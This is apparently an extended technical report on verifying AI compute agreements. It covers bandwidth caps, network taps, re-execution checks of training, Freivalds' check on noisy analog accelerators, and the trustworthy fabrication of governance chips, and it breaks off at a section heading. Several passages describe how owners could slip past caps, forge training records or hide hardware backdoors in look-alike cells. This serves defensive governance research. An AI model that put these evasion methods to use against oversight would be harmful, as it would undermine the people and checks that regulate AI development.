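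The company estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual. That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis, and nobody has yet built or attacked the system. The design would also restrict honest users, because each pod could only answer inference requests, so web searches and other tools would have to run outside it.

The emphasis on memory is sound even if the estimate is wrong. Rahman also recommends requiring owners to register clusters above a memory threshold, because a bandwidth cap alone cannot prevent owners from training models that fit inside a pod.

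### Where the cap could be enforced

O'Gara and colleagues consider enforcement in accelerators, network equipment and cluster management software. The software already has detailed information about how the chips are connected, but an owner might easily alter it. Hardware is harder to alter but usually has information only about its immediate neighbours. The entries for optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, are inferences from their function.

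| Location | What it could limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Every link that leaves the chip | The cap moves with the chip | Each maker has to build it in |
| Network card | Traffic between servers | Works with any accelerator in the server | Misses direct links between accelerators |
| Switch | Traffic between everything connected to it | One device covers many accelerators | An owner can connect cables around it; it may slow other work |
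| Optical transceiver | One fibre link | Needs no change to the accelerator | An owner can unplug it and fit an ordinary one |

Network cards seem the most practical place to start. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a 2026 prototype by Amodo that uses network cards with their own processors to limit a server tray's bandwidth. An inspector would still have to check the tray for other connections, including wireless ones.

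Encrypting the links between chips could strengthen a cap in the accelerator, because whoever issues the keys controls which chips can communicate, as with FlexHEG's interlock. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs already encrypt their links, so a future design might need only a different way of issuing keys. The chip would also have to control its PCIe connection, since data could otherwise travel between pods through the host CPU.

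### Optical links and analog accelerators

Copper cables currently limit the size of fast pods. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains that a passive electrical link at 224 gigabits per second reaches only about one metre, which restricts a pod to a single rack of roughly 72 to 144 GPUs. Photonic links could connect more than 1,152 GPUs.

With optical links, a regulator could no longer treat a rack as the boundary of a pod. A pod of 1,152 GPUs would have 16 times the memory of a pod of 72 of the same GPUs, which would shrink Lucid Computing's 60-fold memory shortage to less than fourfold. A rule written for copper-linked racks would therefore need a maximum pod size before optical links became common. If makers put the optics inside the accelerator's package, owners could no longer swap the transceivers, but each accelerator maker would have to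 build in the cap.

Nvidia controls the design of its own links and could add a bandwidth cap at both ends. But Ethernet is an open standard, so an owner could replace a capped switch with a compatible one from another company. To prevent this, accelerators from different makers would have to recognise one another's keys and block fast connections to unapproved devices. SPDM already gives devices a common way to prove their identity, but the makers would still have to agree on who approves connections.

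Analog and photonic accelerators can use the same network equipment as GPUs, because designs such as Lightmatter's processor and the prototype of Meyer and colleagues connect through PCIe or Ethernet. A bandwidth cap in the server's network card or the data centre's switch would limit their outside traffic without changing their analog or photonic cores. If a vendor later added direct optical links between its accelerators, traffic could bypass the network card, as it can with Nvidia's links.

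The size of a fixed set is harder to carry over to analog chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 128 chips as an example, which is plenty for inference on modern GPUs. IBM's 64-core analog chip holds about 4.2 million weights in its arrays. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 16,700 of these chips, so a limit of 128 would prevent ordinary inference with a large model whose weights stay in the arrays. For analog hardware, a regulator should probably define the set by how many weights it can hold and how fast it computes, rather than by its number of chips.

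### Observing traffic with network taps

A network tap copies the data on a link so an inspector can check it. Baker and colleagues propose taps that both sides of an agreement have examined. The taps would intercept data between accelerators, and a trusted system would compare it with the work the owner declared. FlexHEG's interlock could do the same job.

Taps can provide information that a cap cannot. For example, a record of requests and answers could help show which of two models a pod was running, even if both produced the same amount of traffic. With taps, inspectors could also allow declared training to run at full speed.

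Tapping the interconnect takes more trust and more work than capping its bandwidth. A cap needs only a count of bytes, whereas a tap may collect customers' data or a developer's secrets. If the accelerators encrypt their links, the tap also needs the keys. Without them, it can record only the volume and timing of the traffic. Baker and colleagues think that some taps could be retrofitted to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. They list as an open problem how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

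On analog accelerators, a tap could read the digital data going in and out but, like the interlock, could not observe what happens inside the core.

### The draft US rule of March 2026

The United States considered using limits on clustering in its export controls. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, based on a Reuters report, describes a draft rule from March 2026. Even shipments below 1,000 chips might have needed a licence, with an exemption only if the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and prevented the buyer from linking them into clusters. Buyers of 200,000 chips or more would have had to admit export control officers to their sites and either invest in American AI data centres or provide security guarantees.

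The condition on small shipments was meant to stop buyers from combining several exempt shipments into a large cluster. But a ban on all linking would have ruled out even an ordinary eight-GPU server, so the final rule would have needed to define a permitted pod. It would also have needed a method of enforcement, and a month later Ansari rated limits inside the chip as speculative.

The rule never took effect, and the US government has since launched a programme to authorise exporters of AI technology packages, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The idea of selling chips in fixed sets does not depend on that draft. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, lists it among the ways to make exported chips less useful in restricted regions or for prohibited purposes.

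### Inference on many separate machines

A cap does little to limit large-scale inference. An owner with 1,000 pods can run a copy of the same model in each and serve about 1,000 times as many requests as with one, because the pods don't need to exchange anything and each one's traffic with its users stays below the cap. The cap is meant to leave inference alone, but this means it cannot control how widely someone deploys a model.

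A limit on interconnect bandwidth may also miss some training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, combines a lot of inference with a small amount of conventional training. Separate pods could make the attempts with little communication. Another method, LoRA, trains only a small number of weights, so it produces far fewer gradients to exchange. They did not test either method.

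A cap would also hardly affect analog accelerators, which mostly run inference. To limit inference on many separate machines, a regulator would need a mechanism that works on each one, such as an offline licence.

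## Checking training by re-execution when results do not repeat exactly

A cap on bandwidth can slow undeclared training, but it is not evidence that a declared run took place as described. A verifier can get some of that evidence through re-execution, which means running part of the claimed computation again and comparing the results. The comparison is simple if the same computation always gives the same answer. Digital accelerators come close to this, and software can remove the remaining differences. An analog core gives a slightly different answer each time, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

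### Checkpoints and sampled segments

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for developers to prove that they trained a model, for example after someone steals it.

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights as checkpoints. It also records the settings, which examples it used at each step, and a signature of those examples so that it cannot swap them later.
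2. The developer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights, which should look random or come with their own record. Otherwise a thief could present a stolen model as a lucky starting point.
4. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps that follow it, and measures the distance between its own result and the next checkpoint.
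5. If the distance is below a set tolerance for every segment it tries, the verifier accepts the record.

The verifier can reduce computation by rerunning only a random sample of segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier reruns s of them, it misses every false one with probability (1 − f)ˢ. With 1% of segments false and 300 reruns, the probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In a run of 10,000 segments, those reruns would take 3% of the original computation. Jia and colleagues instead rerun the segments with the largest weight changes, because shortcuts in forging a record tend to produce large changes. Other researchers have since produced false records that pass the original checks.

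### Training transcripts for regulators

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to rules on large training runs and calls the record a training transcript. A chip's own firmware would log hashed snapshots of its weights at random moments, much as FlexHEG's guarantee processor would. The developer would later have to supply a transcript that leads to those weights.

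Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 and taking a snapshot every ten days on average. About 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

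Unlike a model thief, a developer hiding a training run knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than it used on the run. Shavit suggests making the chip log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when the developer cannot know which weights the chip will later record. This is harder with reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret.

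To protect the developer's data, the reruns would take place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list another open problem, detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. Even a perfect rerun shows only that the declared work is genuine. The verifier still has to work out, perhaps from power readings, whether the chips had time for other work.

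Snapshots would have to change on an analog chip, because two readings of the same conductance differ slightly and their hashes would not match. The controller could instead hash the digital weights it sends to the core. But if the chip adjusts its conductances directly during training, there may be no digital copy to hash. Shavit suggests permanently joining a chip that lacks attestation to a host CPU that has it, and having the CPU organise the logging. That might suit an analog core with a very simple controller.

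### Why digital runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds to 1.01. GPUs split sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split them differently, so their results can differ slightly.

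These differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier for 78,000 steps and expressed errors as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Forcing the software to use repeatable operations reduced this to 0.569, but it slowed training considerably and did not help with a larger classifier. The segments being re-executed therefore have to be short. Restarting from checkpoints saved about every 390 steps kept the error well below that of a full rerun.

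Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the differences between runs entirely. They could already get identical results from GPUs of the same type by fixing the random seed and using repeatable operations. To match results across types, they computed in 64-bit precision and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences.

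A few values still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor follows the log when its own result is also near one. The auditor needed 20 to 25 such corrections per training step, fewer than one for every ten million logged values.

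This method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The tolerance can then be zero, so the two sides can compare hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge then has to rerun only the segment of training that ends at that checkpoint.

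The main drawback is storage. For the language model, the log took up about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, training even this small model on a trillion tokens would produce about 39 petabytes. Training with this method also took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many chips to future work. Baker and colleagues have since outlined ways to make inference repeatable as well.

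Cryptographic proofs would make reruns unnecessary, but Ansari ranks them among the least mature mechanisms. Srivastava and colleagues cite one system that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images. Their own method took six seconds to train and audit a comparable step.

### What analog hardware adds

Analog cores have several sources of error, and averaging repeated runs removes only some of them.

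| Source | Cause | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Device mismatch | Small manufacturing differences | Fixed for one device |
| Programming error | The controller sets a weight imprecisely | Fixed until the controller sets the weight again |
| Drift | Slow changes in materials or temperature | Changes between runs |
| Thermal noise | Random motion of electrons | New at every run |
| Shot noise | Current and light arrive as separate electrons and photons | New at every run |

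Shot noise limits precision, and calibration cannot remove it. A pulse averaging N photons varies by about √N photons, so 10,000 photons give an error of 1%. Reducing that error tenfold takes 100 times as much light.

If one part of the error is fixed and the rest is random, averaging k runs gives

total error = √(fixed² + random² / k)

The photonic prototype of Meyer and colleagues roughly follows this formula. Its error is 19% in a single pass. If its 3% floor is the fixed part of that error, the random part is √(19² − 3²) ≈ 18.8%, and the error with four passes should be about 9.8%. The measured error was 11%.

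Some errors that are otherwise fixed change during training, because rewriting the weights at every step introduces new programming errors. Conductance also drifts over time. With a drift exponent of 0.05, a phase-change memory cell loses about 3% of its conductance between the first day and the second, so even the same chip would give a different result the next day unless something corrected for the drift.

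Good final accuracy does not mean that the intermediate results match. The classifier that Le Gallo and colleagues ran on IBM's analog chip came within a percentage point of its software version's accuracy. But many different networks can reach the same accuracy, so a verifier cannot tell from the accuracy which one the chip ran.

Controlled rounding would not work on analog hardware. A 32-bit number has a rounding error of at most about 0.000006%, which leaves plenty of room to round away small disagreements. Hiding analog noise of 1% of the full range might require rounding steps 6% of that range wide, which would leave only about 17 distinct values, or roughly four bits.

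### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier that tolerates noise from honest training runs will also accept some false claims. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that different checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance, because a distance reduces all the weights to a single number. Suppose noise moves each of a million weights by about 0.001. The Euclidean distance is then about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. A dishonest trainer could move one weight by 1, leave the rest exact and get the same distance. The verifier should therefore also check the largest change in any single weight.

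Frequent checks require a wider tolerance. If the noise follows a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations would wrongly flag about 2,700 honest results in a million. A limit of five would wrongly flag fewer than one in a million but also miss larger falsified deviations.

A small bias can also build up over many steps. Suppose random noise has a standard deviation of σ per step, and a dishonest trainer adds a push of 0.1σ in the same direction each time. No single-step check would notice. If errors simply add up, then after 10,000 steps

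random noise: σ × √10,000 = 100σ

steady push: 0.1σ × 10,000 = 1,000σ

To catch this, the verifier should test whether the differences average out to zero over many segments. The method of Srivastava and colleagues gives the trainer much less freedom, because only a couple of dozen rounding choices per step affect the auditor.

Analog noise makes the result of even a single step uncertain, so analog segments probably have to be even shorter than digital ones. But shorter segments need more checkpoints. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 14 petabytes. Checking individual matrix products avoids some of this storage.

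### Freivalds' check

A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 can check a product without recalculating it. Suppose an accelerator claims that y = Wx. The verifier chooses a list of random numbers r and tests whether

r · y = (rᵀW) · x

If the weights W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input is (5, 6), the correct output is (17, 39). With r = (2, 7), the left side is 2·17 + 7·39 = 307. On the right, rᵀW is (2·1 + 7·3, 2·2 + 7·4) = (23, 32), and 23·5 + 32·6 is also 307. If the accelerator had claimed (17, 40), the left side would have been 314.

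A wrong answer passes only if its errors happen to cancel when multiplied by r. So r must stay secret until the accelerator returns its answer, or the accelerator's owner could choose errors that cancel.

Calculating rᵀW takes as many multiplications as the original product, so checking one product this way saves nothing. The saving comes from using the same weights for many inputs. For n inputs, n outputs and a batch of B products, the cost compared with full recalculation is

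(n² + 2nB) / (n²B)

With n = 256, a batch of 64 costs 2.3% of full recalculation and a batch of 1,000 costs 0.9%.

### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used Freivalds' check to let a trusted enclave in an Intel desktop CPU supervise an untrusted GPU. The enclave had the GPU compute each layer's matrix products, checked the results and calculated the non-linear functions itself. In one image classifier, those functions made up only about 1.5% of the computation.

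The enclave kept r secret and calculated rᵀW in advance. For a network with 50 layers, the chance that the enclave would accept any wrong result from the GPU was less than 1 in 22 billion. The system was 6 to 20 times as fast as running the whole network inside the enclave, but still much slower than a GPU without checks, which Tramèr and Boneh put at 50 or more times the enclave's speed.

The division of labour suits analog accelerators, because their digital electronics already calculate the non-linear functions. But Slalom's checks are nearly certain because it converts all values to whole numbers and uses exact arithmetic, so a correctly computed result always matches. Slalom can also hide a user's data from the GPU by adding random numbers to the inputs, but the disguised inputs need 24 bits of precision, far more than an analog core can handle.

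Slalom also covers only inference. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, because the weights change after every batch and rᵀW must be recomputed each time. They suggest very large batches, which would spread that computation over more products. Weights also vary more in size during training, so converting them to whole numbers is harder. When an analog array updates its weights in place, the update produces no output to check, so the verifier would have to test the new weights with further products.

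### Checking noisy products

Freivalds' check can work on noisy answers if the verifier allows some difference between the two sides. Suppose a core has 256 outputs, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and r contains only +1s and −1s. The noise in the check is then

1 × √256 = 16 units

An alarm threshold of three standard deviations is 48 units. If slightly wrong weights in the core shifted one output by 20 units, a single check would raise the alarm only about 4% of the time.

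The verifier can run the same product k times and average the differences. The shift stays at 20 units while the noise shrinks by √k. With 16 runs it falls to

16 / √16 = 4 units

The threshold falls to 12 units, and the alarm now sounds about 98% of the time. Rerunning one in every thousand products 16 times would add 1.6% to the accelerator's work.

The runs have to be new, because checking one saved answer with 16 different choices of r measures its total error more precisely but cannot separate noise from falsification. Averaging therefore helps to detect wrong weights that are still in the core, but is much less useful for exposing a single answer that someone falsified in the past.

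Averaging repeated passes does not remove a device's fixed errors, which the verifier cannot distinguish from wrong weights. Based on the photonic prototype's figures, the fixed error would exceed the remaining random error after about 39 passes. To improve the check beyond that point, the verifier would need a reliable record of that device's fixed errors. Inspectors would have to witness the making of this record and update it regularly.

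### Logs, noise models and the original device

| Method | Errors that remain | What the verifier needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log converter outputs and check each product | Noise in one product, plus fixed errors | A trusted logger and a digital processor | Very large logs |
| Digital replay with a noise model | Anything the model gets wrong, growing with each step | An accurate model of the device | The owner can exaggerate the noise |
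| Rerun on the same device | Random noise, drift and new programming errors | Access to the device | The owner may have altered it |

Logging converter outputs looks the most promising of the three. The verifier starts each check from the logged values, so errors do not build up from one product to the next. A full log for an array with 256 converters, each producing a billion one-byte samples per second, would grow by 256 gigabytes per second. A guarantee processor could instead keep a random sample of one in a million products and apply Freivalds' check to them, which would cut the log to 256 kilobytes per second. The choice of products would have to stay secret until the core had returned its results.

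For a loop that settles between conversions, such as the one in Microsoft's optical computer, the verifier could run one more round digitally on the final values and check whether they stay the same, within the tolerance.

Digital replay needs no analog hardware, so it would fit the trusted cluster that Shavit proposes. The verifier would simulate the segment many times with random noise and check whether the claimed result was plausible. But the noise model would probably come from the maker or the owner, and an owner who overstated the noise would get a wider tolerance.

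Rerunning the work on the original device removes most of the mismatch. Shavit suggests that inspectors could take chips to a neutral site, which would let them rerun the work without entering the data centre. But an analog core would need recalibrating after the move, and writing an old checkpoint back into it would introduce new programming errors. This method is probably most useful for settling a dispute raised by a less demanding check.

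Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on analog training. Jia, Srivastava and their colleagues worked with digital hardware, where a single step repeats almost perfectly. Analog inference would be an easier place to start because the weights do not change, so one calculation of rᵀW would serve for many inputs and a record of the device's fixed errors would stay accurate for longer.

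## Trusted fabrication of governance chips on mature nodes

Several of these checks rely on a trusted logger or a guarantee processor to pick random samples and sign the records. In an agreement between rival states, one of them or its ally will probably have made that chip. The chip's owner may fear a hidden function for spying or sabotage, and the other side may fear a deliberate flaw that lets the owner forge records. Petrie and Aarne therefore want third parties to be able to confirm that a guarantee processor contains neither.

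That would be extremely hard for an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors, but it may be feasible for a small, separate governance chip that only holds keys, counts, signs, and opens or closes a gate. Such a chip could be made on a mature node, an older manufacturing process with larger features.

### Six obstacles to trusting an AI chip

Baker and colleagues list six challenges to relying on the security features inside AI chips. The last column of the table is an inference about how a small separate chip would change each challenge.

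| Challenge | In AI chips | In a small governance chip |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated leading companies' security features | Fewer functions to get wrong, but little record of its own |
| Weak security practices | Makers rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their chips, and seldom give security its own dedicated circuits | The whole chip is for security, and outsiders can test a published design |
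| Performance against security | Makers have reasons to put speed and early release first | The chip can be slow |
| Untrusted supply chain | The verifier may trust neither the designer nor the manufacturer | Inspectors can image it, and several factories can make it |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner may control the building and the network | No improvement; it still needs an enclosure |
| Lack of adaptability | Nobody can repair most hardware flaws after manufacture | Replacement is cheaper if the chip is removable |

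A governance chip separate from the accelerator would be much cheaper to replace than the accelerator itself. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At an assumed price of $20 each, replacing 4 million governance chips would cost $80 million, plus the work of opening and resealing the enclosures.

Older processes also give states a wider choice of foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. But a sound chip could still be a decoy, and Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier has to confirm that a root of trust is connected to the rest of the system. The larger features produced by older processes are also easier for an attacker to alter, which is another reason to seal the chip in an enclosure.

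### Comparing finished chips with their designs

A state that trusts neither the designer nor the foundry must verify that the design contains no hidden function and that the finished chip matches the design. To check the match, inspectors can strip a chip down to its lowest layers, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files.

Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this in 2023 on four chips with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre features. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that they could not alter existing chips, so one member of the team secretly changed the design files. The others then searched for differences without knowing what or where they were. They found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million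 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build digital logic.

That is about one false alarm per 3,000 cells, few enough for people to check by hand. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. At four transistors per cell, it would have 20 billion cells and, at the same rate, produce nearly 7 million false alarms. A small chip is therefore much easier to inspect, even ignoring feature size.

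Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same pictures to find out why the smallest chip was hardest. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. Averaging 50 examples of each type of cell removed most of the dust and noise. The table covers the 24 changes in which one cell replaced another.

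| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 | Different cells with identical vias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 pair |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 | None |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 pair |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 pairs |

The new method found every replaced cell, but bright specks in the 65-nanometre images caused thousands of false alarms. The 2023 method handled those images well, so inspectors should probably use both. Checking the 28-nanometre chip on a laptop took about 26 hours of computing and manual review, not counting the time to prepare and photograph the chip.

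Better microscopes would not fully solve the problem, because some cells with different, often opposite, functions have vias in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues showed in design files, but not on a fabricated chip, that an attacker could use these look-alikes to hide a backdoor in a small processor. They found that cells resembled one another much more at 28 nanometres than on the three older processes, and they expect the trend to continue on newer ones. This supports using a mature node, although they studied only one cell library per process and even the 90-nanometre library had an identical pair.

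Designers can avoid the look-alike cells. Banning the nine affected cell types from a 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert a banned cell, but that cell would look different from the one it replaced.

Both studies assumed that the original design was honest and that the attacker only changed or swapped cells. A foundry could also change the doping, the impurities that control how a transistor behaves, without changing the visible layout. Some microscopes can reveal doping, but imaging a whole chip with them would be expensive.

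This kind of inspection also destroys the chip. Inspecting one chip might expose a change made to the whole production run, but a few substituted chips are harder to catch. If 5% of a shipment were substitutes, inspectors would have to destroy about 60 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including at least one substitute.

### Seeing through a chip with infrared light

Inspectors also need to know that the chip in the machine is like the ones they destroyed. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a way to photograph chips that are already on a circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera can record that light without its infrared filter. The method works on packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed, which are common.

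The pictures show memory blocks, data converters and areas of logic, but not individual gates. Each pixel covers 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres, while a typical gate on a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall. The method could therefore reveal an extra block of circuitry but not a swapped cell, and it cannot detect changes in doping.

Huang proposes combining the pictures with a self-test. The chip would mix data from its normal operation with data from the test into one checksum, so that faking the right answer would take extra circuits. He roughly estimates that a few bits of such data would make those circuits large enough to see at 28 nanometres. Smaller processes would need more bits, which again favours older ones. Huang has demonstrated the photography but not the combined test.

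Inspectors could photograph every governance chip just before sealing the enclosure and destroy a random few to confirm their design. The photographs would then link each installed chip, at least roughly, to the confirmed design.

### Sharing a signature among three chips

States can also avoid relying on any single chip by using threshold signatures, in which several chips hold shares of a private key and a set number of them must contribute to each signature. For example, there could be three chips, one from each of two rival states' foundries and one from a neutral country, with any two able to sign.

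A private key of 7 can be split among the three chips using a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The chips receive the next three points, 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. Real systems use numbers of about 256 bits and keep only remainders after division by a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

One common type of signature has the form

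signature = r − e × key

where r is a secret random number used only once and e is a hash that depends on the message. Let r be 20, shared along a line that rises by 4, and let e be 2. Each chip applies the formula to its own shares.

| Chip | Share of key | Share of r | Its part of the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 24 | 24 − 2 × 10 = 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 28 | 28 − 2 × 13 = 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 | 32 − 2 × 16 = 0 |

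Any two parts give the same signature:

chips 1 and 2: 2 × 4 − 2 = 6

chips 2 and 3: 3 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 6

chips 1 and 3: (3 × 4 − 0) / 2 = 6

Signing with the whole key, 7, would also have given 20 − 2 × 7 = 6. A verifier checks the result against one public key, as with an ordinary signature, and no chip ever has to hold the whole key. In practice the chips also create the key together, so nobody knows it even at the start.

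The number of chips that must sign determines what a compromised chip can do. Suppose each chip independently has a 10% chance of being compromised.

| Chips needed | Chance that bad chips can forge a signature | Chance that bad chips can block one |
|---|---|---|
| The only chip | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three chips to agree seems best for attestation, because a blocked report is visible and inspectors can replace the chip that blocked it. Requiring only two of the three is safer for licences, since one side could otherwise use its chip to shut down a rival's accelerators. But if the neutral foundry secretly favoured one side, that side would control two chips and could forge licences.

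### The Myst prototype

*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes Myst, a shared-signature device built from 120 commercial smart-card chips in 40 groups of three. The chips in each group come from different manufacturers. All three must take part in signing, so the key stays secret even if two are malicious and working together.

To create a key, each chip first sends the others a hash of its contribution. The chips reveal their contributions only after exchanging all the hashes, so a malicious chip cannot base its contribution on the others' to control the resulting key.

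A signature took about 517 milliseconds whether one chip or ten took part, because the chips worked in parallel. Most of that time came from the limits of the smart cards' programming interface. The figure excludes a 169-millisecond preparatory step, which the device completed in advance. All 40 groups together produced 77 signatures per second.

Myst protects against faulty or malicious chips, but Mavroudis and colleagues assume that its software is sound and that someone trustworthy sets up the device. If all the chips come from one design house, Myst protects only against tampering during manufacture, because a flaw in the shared design would affect every chip. Rival states would therefore need either three separate designs or one that all of them had examined.

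Splitting a key also does not ensure that the chips receive true data. Each of the three chips would need its own connection to the accelerator, and they would have to compare their counts. For the gate, a designer could use three parallel paths, each with two switches in series. A different pair of chips would close the switches on each path, so any two chips could open the gate without a separate voting circuit that everyone had to trust.

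### An open design in production

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, is a possible starting point for a shared design. It provides secure boot, key management and cryptographic functions. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) reports that, after seven years of development, the chip was in Chromebooks on sale to the public. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, makes the first version. *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment*, from lowRISC, which manages the project, adds that Google was also preparing to use the chip in its data centres and that Caliptra already reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits.

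Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes laboratory tests of engineering samples and production chips that assumed a strong attacker. The German institute worked with the design teams, and its findings led to several measures to harden the chip.

OpenTitan shows that companies can publish a security chip's design and still sell it in ordinary products. A treaty would need more, because China might trust neither the design, which Google and its partners led, nor the first version, which a single company makes. However, because the design is open, other states could examine it and have their own foundries make the chip. Every foundry has its own library of cells, so these states would have to compare each version with the published design.

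### What a slow chip can do

Dorschel and colleagues designed 65- and 28-nanometre versions of a small processor, both to run at 50 megahertz under the worst operating conditions. This is a cautious speed for such processes, so it gives a conservative estimate of what a governance chip could do.

One of Myst's groups could produce over 160,000 signatures a day, which is fast enough for an accelerator that might need only a few licences and reports. Only location checks need a faster reply, so the chip would have to sign after the timed exchange.

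An analog array might complete a billion matrix-vector products per second, or 20 for every clock cycle of a 50-megahertz governance chip, which is too many for the chip to count individually. A simple divider circuit beside the array could send one pulse for every 1,024 products, giving the chip about 51 cycles to record each pulse. Inspectors would then have to check the divider as well as the chip.

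Gating is also fast enough. If the chip needed 1,000 cycles to decide whether to close the weight path, the decision would take 20 microseconds.

Inspecting all the traffic is far beyond it. Baker and colleagues put the traffic at a single network tap at 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte per second. Using Petrie and Aarne's figure of 75 simple operations to encrypt and authenticate a byte, and assuming one operation per cycle, the chip could handle

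50 million / 75 ≈ 0.67 megabytes per second

That is 150,000 times too slow for the lower figure. At 1 gigahertz it would still be 7,500 times too slow. Dedicated encryption circuits would narrow the gap, but interpreting the data takes more computation than encrypting it.

The chip could instead check one in a million of the same array's products, or 1,000 per second. If the array has 256 inputs and 256 outputs and its weights stay fixed, Freivalds' check needs about 512 multiplications per product, which comes to roughly half a million multiplications per second. A 50-megahertz processor could do this even if each multiplication took tens of cycles.

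A practical design might therefore use two chips. A fast chip on a modern process would handle the traffic, and a slow, well-inspected one would hold the keys, choose the samples and control the gate. The fast chip could still hide or alter data before the slow chip received it, so some samples would have to come directly from the accelerator.

### The same foundries can make ungoverned cores

Analog and photonic accelerators do not need the newest processes either. PACE and the IBM, EnCharge and Lightmatter devices use controllers made on 12 to 28 nanometre processes. Photonic cores guide light through channels a few hundred nanometres wide, so they gain little from the smallest features. The wide choice of foundries makes a governance chip easier to trust, but it also helps buyers obtain accelerators without one.

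This choice of foundries helps evaders more than regulators. Three foundries that are unlikely to conspire are enough to make a shared governance chip, but an owner who wants ungoverned cores needs just one willing foundry. To prevent this, a regulator would need every capable foundry to cooperate, including those in rival states.

The overlap is only partial, because far fewer foundries offer 12 to 16 nanometre processes than processes at 28 nanometres and above, and a photonic core also needs specialised manufacturing and packaging. Infrared inspection might help customs officers recognise unlabelled analog chips, since the data converters and memory arrays in Huang's pictures are easy to identify. But ordinary chips contain these parts too. The touchscreen controller Huang photographed has several of both, so officers would need reference pictures to tell an accelerator from a phone component.

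## Which chips the law covers

Makers will add a governance chip or any other mechanism only if a law or an important customer requires it. The closest the United States has to such a law is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make exporters show that their advanced AI chips have not ended up in countries such as China. But exporters could comply without adding anything to the chip, and which chips the bill covers depends on an export classification that uses a measure better suited to digital processors than to analog ones.

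### The bill's progress

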